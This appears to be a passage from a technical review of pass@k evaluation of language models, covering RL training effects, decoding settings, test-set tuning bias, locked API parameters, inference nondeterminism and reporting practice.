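Inserting such words by rule does not work. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" wherever the base model started a new section after a formula, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. The benefit depends on placing the token where a check is needed.

The hybrid also keeps more of the base model's variety. Among 16 outputs for a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. This suggests that the trained model is weak at large k because its outputs vary too little, and that the token preferences it learned are still useful when sampling is more varied. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this does not show that training created solutions the base model could never produce. The hybrid also runs both models for every token, so its lead holds for equal numbers of attempts, not equal computation.

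### Training that avoids the crossing

Standard RLVR has a blind spot on the problems that decide pass@k at large k. GRPO draws a group of outputs for each problem, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes its "advantage", which sets the direction and size of the update:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is its standard deviation. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every output fails, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. On a problem with p = 0.01, all the outputs fail 92% of the time in groups of eight and 72% of the time in groups of 32, so with groups of eight the training signal comes mostly from problems the model already solves fairly often. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the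 trained one.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues address this blind spot. They draw up to 256 outputs per problem to sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs, then select ten that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve within 256. A stronger "teacher" model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model trains briefly on them before standard GRPO resumes on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times.

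Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. Part of the gain comes from the teacher, which supplies solutions that the model could not find by itself. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model works differently from RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve.

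Other methods avoid the crossing without a teacher by keeping the model's outputs varied during training. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, add a bonus for entropy to the GRPO objective. A fixed bonus is hard to set, because a small one has little effect and a large one can make the outputs incoherent. They therefore adjust it for each problem q:

$$\lambda(q) = \alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ \rho - g(q))}{\rho}$$

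where g(q) is the share of correct outputs in the group and ρ is a threshold, set at 0.2. Problems that the model solves more than 20% of the time get no bonus, and those it never solves get the full α. The method raises α slightly whenever the model's entropy falls below 40% of its starting value, and lowers it when the entropy is above that level.

They measured pass@k for Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the 30 of AIME 2025. The table also includes a simpler variant of GRPO that loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability:

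| Model | 2024, k = 1 | 2024, k = 32 | 2024, k = 256 | 2025, k = 1 | 2025, k = 32 | 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11.5 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 8.8 | 35.5 | 50.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 20.5 | 47.0 | 63.7 | 18.5 | 34.3 | 47.1 |
| Looser limit | 27.1 | 61.5 | 69.5 | 21.1 | 46.9 | 54.6 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 31.4 | 63.2 | 72.4 | 25.1 | 48.9 | 62.8 |

Standard GRPO and the base model swap places between k = 16 and k = 32 in both years. The model with the adaptive bonus and the model with the looser limit both stay above the base model at every k up to 256, so the adaptive bonus is not the only way to avoid a crossing.

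At k = 256, the adaptive method leads the base model by the equivalent of only two or three problems on AIME 2024 and about four on AIME 2025. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues also chose each trained model's checkpoint by its pass@1 on AIME 2025, which favours the trained models on that year's problems but not directly on those of 2024. They do not state their evaluation temperature. Their method deliberately keeps entropy higher, so some of its advantage over standard GRPO at large k could come from a flatter distribution. That would not easily explain its lead at k = 1, where flatter sampling usually lowers the score.

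The subject matter can also make a difference. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 92,000 problems from six areas, including mathematics, code, logic and tables. On Zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, both trained models improved on their base models' pass@k. Cheng and colleagues think such puzzles are rare in the text that base models learn from. If so, a base model would have few low-probability solutions for training to remove, so training could add solutions without losing many. They also found that the relation between the trained and base curves varied with model size, temperature and top-p.

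## Which comparisons between models are fair?

Changing k, the temperature or top-p can reverse the ranking of two models, and published evaluations often use different settings. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the AIME 2024 scores of 21 open reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Developers averaged scores over 1 to 64 runs. The developers of the s1.1 family ran the benchmark 64 times at temperature 0, where every run should in theory give the same answers.

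### How far the settings move a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues then measured pass@1 for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1, with top-p at 0.9, changed a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top-p from 0 to 1, with the temperature at 0.8, changed it by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better accuracy but less consistent results across runs.

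Varying only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, also changed the scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with 20 seeds and reported a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 can't be a standard deviation on AIME 2024, because with 30 problems the standard deviation of one run's score is at most about 9 points. In their final results, it never exceeds 8.9 on that benchmark. Fifteen points is more plausibly the gap between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which is still enough to reverse most published rankings of models this close together.

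The same model also scored differently on five computer clusters, by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this is chance, because if a single run has a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages will differ by about 4 points even on identical hardware. The hardware effect is therefore probably real but smaller than 8 points.

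Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times with tuned settings. They tested Open-RS, a set of three models trained by reinforcement learning, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, against 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, scored 37.0%, about three standard errors higher.

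Evaluators should run small benchmarks at least ten times and report the mean and standard deviation. They should tune temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keep them fixed across tasks. They should allow long outputs, use the prompt format each model was trained on, and check answers with software that recognises equivalent expressions. They should run everything in a standard software environment and publish their code, prompts and outputs.

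This advice deals well with noise and formatting. It is less complete on tuning, because Hochlehnert and colleagues do not set aside separate problems for tuning, and they wrote the advice with pass@1 in mind.

### The same settings for every model

Giving every model the same temperature and top-p is simple, and it prevents tuning these settings more for one model than for another. But the same temperature can make one model's outputs much more varied than another's, as with base models and their further-trained versions.

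*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) compared three models on 240 short arithmetic problems without truncation. When decoding changed from greedy to T = 1, the accuracy of OLMoE-7B, a base model, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. The scores of two models trained to follow instructions changed little: Qwen2.5-3B went from 11.7% to 12.1% and Mixtral-8x7B from 30.4% to 30.3%. Comparing all three at T = 1 would therefore have put only the base model at a disadvantage. This evidence is weak, because the fall amounts to about five problems and only one of the three models was a base model.

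Using the same settings for every model can also favour one of them. If developers choose the temperature that works best for their own model and then use it for the others, only their own model has been tuned.

### Each model's best settings for each k

Tuning every model separately for every k comes closest to measuring what each can achieve with k outputs, but it takes a lot of compute. Choosing among 11 temperatures for pass@100, with 200 outputs on each of 30 tuning problems, requires 66,000 outputs per model. The trained model of Zhang and colleagues averaged 6,500 tokens per answer, and at that length the 66,000 outputs would total about 430 million tokens.

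The tuning problems must differ from the test problems but resemble them. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-Nemotron-8B did best with T = 0.8 and top-p = 0.9 on BRUMO, a mathematics competition, but with T = 0.3 and top-p = 0.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Tuning on one and testing on the other would understate the model's performance. This finding also weakens the case for fixing one setting across all tasks, although a single setting is more realistic for a chatbot, whose next question could be of any kind.

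A curve that uses the best temperature at each k, like the one Chen and colleagues plotted for Codex, doesn't show how the model performs at any single temperature.

### The bias from tuning on the test set

An evaluator who tries several settings on the test problems and reports the best of the noisy scores will overstate the model, even if the settings make no difference. Suppose every setting has the same true accuracy and one run of the benchmark has a standard deviation of 5 points, close to what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME 2024. The best score then exceeds the truth by this much on average:

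| Settings tried | One run per setting | Ten runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 11 (temperatures) | 7.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 121 (temperature and top-p) | 12.9 points | 4.1 points |

A developer who tries 11 temperatures on a new model and compares the best score with a rival's published score can report a gain of about 8 points even if the two models are equally good. If the developer runs the same search on both models, the biases from picking the best score partly cancel, though the model with noisier scores gains more.

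Chen and colleagues report HumanEval scores for GPT-Neo, an open model from outside OpenAI, of 6.4% for pass@1 and 21.3% for pass@100. Each is the best score from T = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on the test problems, which biases it upwards. With 200 outputs per problem, the random error in pass@1 is at most about 0.14 points, so choosing the best of three adds only about 0.1 points. The bias in pass@100 could reach about 2 points, because 200 outputs estimate it much less precisely. These biases favour GPT-Neo, so they don't weaken the conclusion that Codex was better. Chen and colleagues also chose Codex's temperatures from its HumanEval results.

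More runs remove the bias from random draws, but the setting that scores best on these 164 problems may still not be the best for new ones. Avoiding this requires tuning on separate problems. If there are too few problems to set some aside, an evaluator can tune on one half and score the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores.

Tuning decoding settings on the test set is fair when a paper discloses it and uses the result as an upper bound. Wang, Ma and colleagues built AutoDeco, which predicts a temperature and a top-p value for every token, and compared it with a fixed temperature and top-p tuned on the test problems. They chose the temperature first, in steps of 0.1, and then chose top-p the same way. They call this baseline "hacking the test set" and note that it is unusable in practice. AutoDeco came within one point of it on every model and benchmark. The baseline is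 not a strict upper bound for fixed settings, because tuning temperature before top-p can miss the best combination.

### Recommended settings and greedy decoding

Running each model with its developer's recommended settings shows roughly what a typical user will get and requires no tuning by evaluators. However, developers usually have single answers in mind, so their settings may produce too little variety for pass@100. Developers may also have chosen the settings using the same benchmark. Some recommend more than one setting. DeepSeek, for example, suggests different temperatures for different uses, as Wang, Ma and colleagues note.

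Greedy decoding applies one rule to every model, and multiplying a model's raw scores by a constant doesn't affect it. It can still rank models in a different order from sampling. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested two models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 and the 30 of HMMT 2025, another competition. For sampling they used T = 1 without truncation and drew 128 outputs per problem:

| Benchmark | Decoding | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B |
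|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Greedy | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| AIME | Sampling, average | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| HMMT | Greedy | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| HMMT | Sampling, average | 43.9% | 44.2% |

With greedy decoding, Qwen3-30B has a clear lead on AIME and GPT-OSS-20B has a clear lead on HMMT, but with sampling their scores are close on both. This is partly because a greedy score uses one output per problem, so the 8-point gap on AIME is a difference of only five problems. A greedy comparison is fair only if users will run both models with greedy decoding.

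### Matched entropy and equal cost

Matching the output entropy of two models, as Yue and colleagues did, helps diagnose why they differ, but it is a poor way to rank them because no user would choose a temperature that way. Entropy per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the method makes most sense for comparing a base model with its trained version, which normally share a vocabulary.

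Comparing models at equal k doesn't account for the length of their outputs. Suppose model X writes 8,000 tokens per answer and solves any problem with probability 0.5, while model Y writes 1,000 tokens and succeeds with probability 0.1. At k = 8, X scores 0.996 and Y scores 0.57. If each model gets 8,000 tokens per problem, X has one attempt and scores 0.5, while Y has eight and scores 0.57.

The same model can use far more output tokens with reasoning on than with it off. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured the longest row of identical items that a model can usually count exactly. They tested 77 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used 224 times as many output tokens in the median case, and the median change in that length was zero.

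Tokens are a fair unit only for models of similar size, since a larger model does more computation per token. Time depends on the hardware and on how many requests it handles at once. Prices reflect what a customer pays, but providers change them. In July, Tech Dev Notes (2026), a log of changes to software documentation, listed output prices of $7.50 per million tokens for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and $2.50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If answers are the same length and the prompt is ignored, one attempt with Gemini 3.6 Flash costs as much as three with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

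Comparisons at equal compute must also count all the work a beam search does. A beam of width 10 extends ten partial outputs at every step, so it uses roughly as much compute as sampling ten outputs, even if the evaluator scores only its first answer. It is fair to compare that first answer with one answer chosen from ten samples without using the hidden tests, but not with pass@10 from ten samples, which relies on oracle selection.

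### Whole curves over k and temperature

Plotting pass@k against k at several temperatures shows where each model leads, which a comparison at one setting can miss. In the pass@k results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR led the model it was trained from on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points at k = 1, 0.6 points at k = 5 and 0.2 points at k = 10. On AMC 2023, it led by 6.1 points at k = 1 but trailed by 1.8 at k = 5 and 1.7 at k = 10.

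Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude from results like these, across four trained models, that training did not consistently reduce the variety of outputs. But their curves stop at k = 10, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests usually took the lead after tens or hundreds of outputs. The curves therefore don't show whether the base models would take the lead at larger k.

Reporting whole curves also gives a developer many scores to search for one where their model leads. With 11 temperatures and five values of k, each model has 55 scores, and a new model will probably lead on at least one by chance. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating k and the tuning rule for the main comparison before they run it. The points along a curve are not independent, so leads at k = 8, 16 and 32 are weaker evidence than three independent leads would be.

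### Models with locked settings

Several of these protocols cannot be used with many commercial models. Dai and Fan tested 205 models in 2026 and found 33 whose temperature they could not control. Of these, 27 models from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family rejected the parameter, five recent Anthropic models rejected or ignored it, and one Google model ignored it. Another 25 models did not accept a seed.

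Users are getting less control over decoding settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, although earlier models often benefited from tuning it. In July 2026, Tech Dev Notes reported that Google had deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. The software developer Schmalbach writes that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three settings, and that future models will return an error if they are set.

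Anthropic has also restricted these parameters. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, drops all three for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a library that does a similar job, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's forum. GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

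An ignored parameter can mislead an evaluator more easily than a rejected one, because it may go unnoticed. If a model's temperature setting is ignored, sweeping it from 0 to 1 will produce a flat curve, and the evaluator may conclude that the model is robust to temperature. The evaluator can check by sending the same open-ended prompt 20 times at each end of the range. If the outputs vary as much at temperature 0 as at 1, the setting probably has no effect.

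Pass@k is still well defined for a model whose decoding settings are locked, provided each request is an independent draw under the same hidden settings. An evaluator can compare such a model with another by measuring which service solves more problems in k requests. The result depends on the provider's decoding settings as well as the model, so it can't show which underlying model is more capable. Reasoning effort is often the main setting the evaluator can still change, and it affects both the score and the cost.

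### Why temperature 0 is not always reproducible

Rounding errors and the batching of requests can make greedy outputs differ between runs, as they did for the coding agents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how the two combine to cause these differences.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ doesn't change the stored value, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab shows that repeating the same calculation on the same batch of requests normally gives exactly the same result. The main cause of varying results is therefore not, as many people assume, that graphics processors run thousands of operations at once and add numbers in an unpredictable order.

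A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so the raw token scores for a given request shift slightly with traffic, enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of work by Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 requests with the same prompt to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Evaluators who run models on their own machines can now get the same guarantee with SGLang, a widely used program for running models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows SGLang by 34% on average. SGLang also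 lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampled outputs repeatable too.

Customers of a commercial service usually don't have that option. Dai and Fan ran their counting test five times on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. At lengths that all five runs covered, the runs agreed on whether the answer was right 83% of the time. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed 87% of the time, so setting the temperature to 0 did not visibly make the results more consistent.

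Ten requests to a commercial service at temperature 0 can return different outputs, and their distribution is unknown. A pass@k score computed from them depends partly on the server's traffic. An evaluator who wants a greedy score from such a service should repeat the whole benchmark and report the average and the spread, but should not present the repeats as pass@k.

### Two examples of reporting in 2026

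*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on writing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. It lists each model's temperature and top-p, marking the settings of two GPT-5 models as undisclosed and not adjustable. The team draws 20 independent outputs per task and uses the unbiased estimator of pass@k for k = 1, 5 and 10. Readers can see what was measured, and 20 outputs are enough for a reasonably stable pass@10.

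Collini and colleagues ran most models at T = 0.6, which they chose because it is common for code, but they ran the two Gemini models at 1.0. Top-p followed each model's default and ranged from 0.8 to 1.0. These differences don't matter for their main question, how different prompts affect the same model, because each model's settings stay fixed. But a ranking of a Qwen model against a Gemini model at k = 10 reflects their settings as well as their abilities. They also compare models using each model's strongest prompt, chosen from ten conditions tried on the same benchmarks, which introduces bias from selecting on the test set.

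Dai and Fan requested greedy decoding from every model and flagged those that could not use it, so that others can exclude them. To measure how much their results varied, they repeated the test five times on ten models. Repeats near the point of failure gave similar results, but some full repeats differed by 20% to 30%. Dai and Fan therefore do not interpret differences of that size between two models, a limit that few evaluations state so plainly.

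### Comparisons that are never valid

Scores at different values of k measure different things. A model that solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt has a pass@10 of 0.65, while a model that solves each with probability 0.3 per attempt has a pass@1 of 0.30. Comparing these two scores would make the weaker model look more than twice as good.

A comparison at different values of k can still show which model is better if the model with fewer attempts scores higher. Pass@k cannot fall as k rises under fixed settings, so if model Y's pass@1 is higher than model X's pass@10, Y leads at every k from 1 to 10. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports such a lead over an earlier model that had four times as many attempts, although a gap of less than one point may be noise.

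Other mismatches allow no such inference:

- **Beam and sampled EM@k as one metric.** A table can show both scores for one model to compare decoding rules, but it can't rank two models by putting one score from each in the same column.
- **Oracle selection against a real selector**, such as one model's pass@50 against the accuracy of a system that has to choose one answer from 50.
- **Independent restarts against successive repairs**, even if both appear as pass@32.
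- **Plug-in estimates with different n**, because their bias depends on n.
- **Different tests or answer checkers.** A stricter test suite lowers p_i for the same programs, and a checker that accepts equivalent expressions raises it.

### What to report

A reader can judge a comparison, and often repeat it, if the evaluator states:

- **k, n and the estimator**, which may be the unbiased formula, a single batch of k outputs, or the first k entries of a ranked list.
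- **Temperature and top-p**, with a note where the provider hides or ignores them, and the reasoning effort where there is one.
- **Beam width, length normalisation and stopping rule**, if the outputs come from beam search.
- **The length limit**, and the share of outputs that reached it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers near a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong.
- **Seeds and runs**, with the spread between runs as well as the average.
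- **The selection rule**, if the system returns one answer from several.
- **What was tuned on which data**, including prompts, and how many settings the evaluator tried for each model.
- **The exact model, provider and date.** Dai and Fan tested eight Claude names sold by one reseller, and all eight led to the same model.
- **A paired confidence interval** for the difference between two models.

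A paired interval compares the models problem by problem. If d_i is the difference between the two models' estimated pass@k on problem i, and s_d is the standard deviation of these differences, the approximate 95% interval for the gap is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N}$$

Pairing the results by problem narrows the interval for the gap between two models, because many problems are easy for both or hard for both. Suppose that on 100 problems both models solve 58, only X solves 12, only Y solves 2, and neither solves 28. X scores 70% and Y scores 60%. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval for the gap of −3 to 23 points, which leaves open whether X is better. The paired interval is 3 to 17 points.
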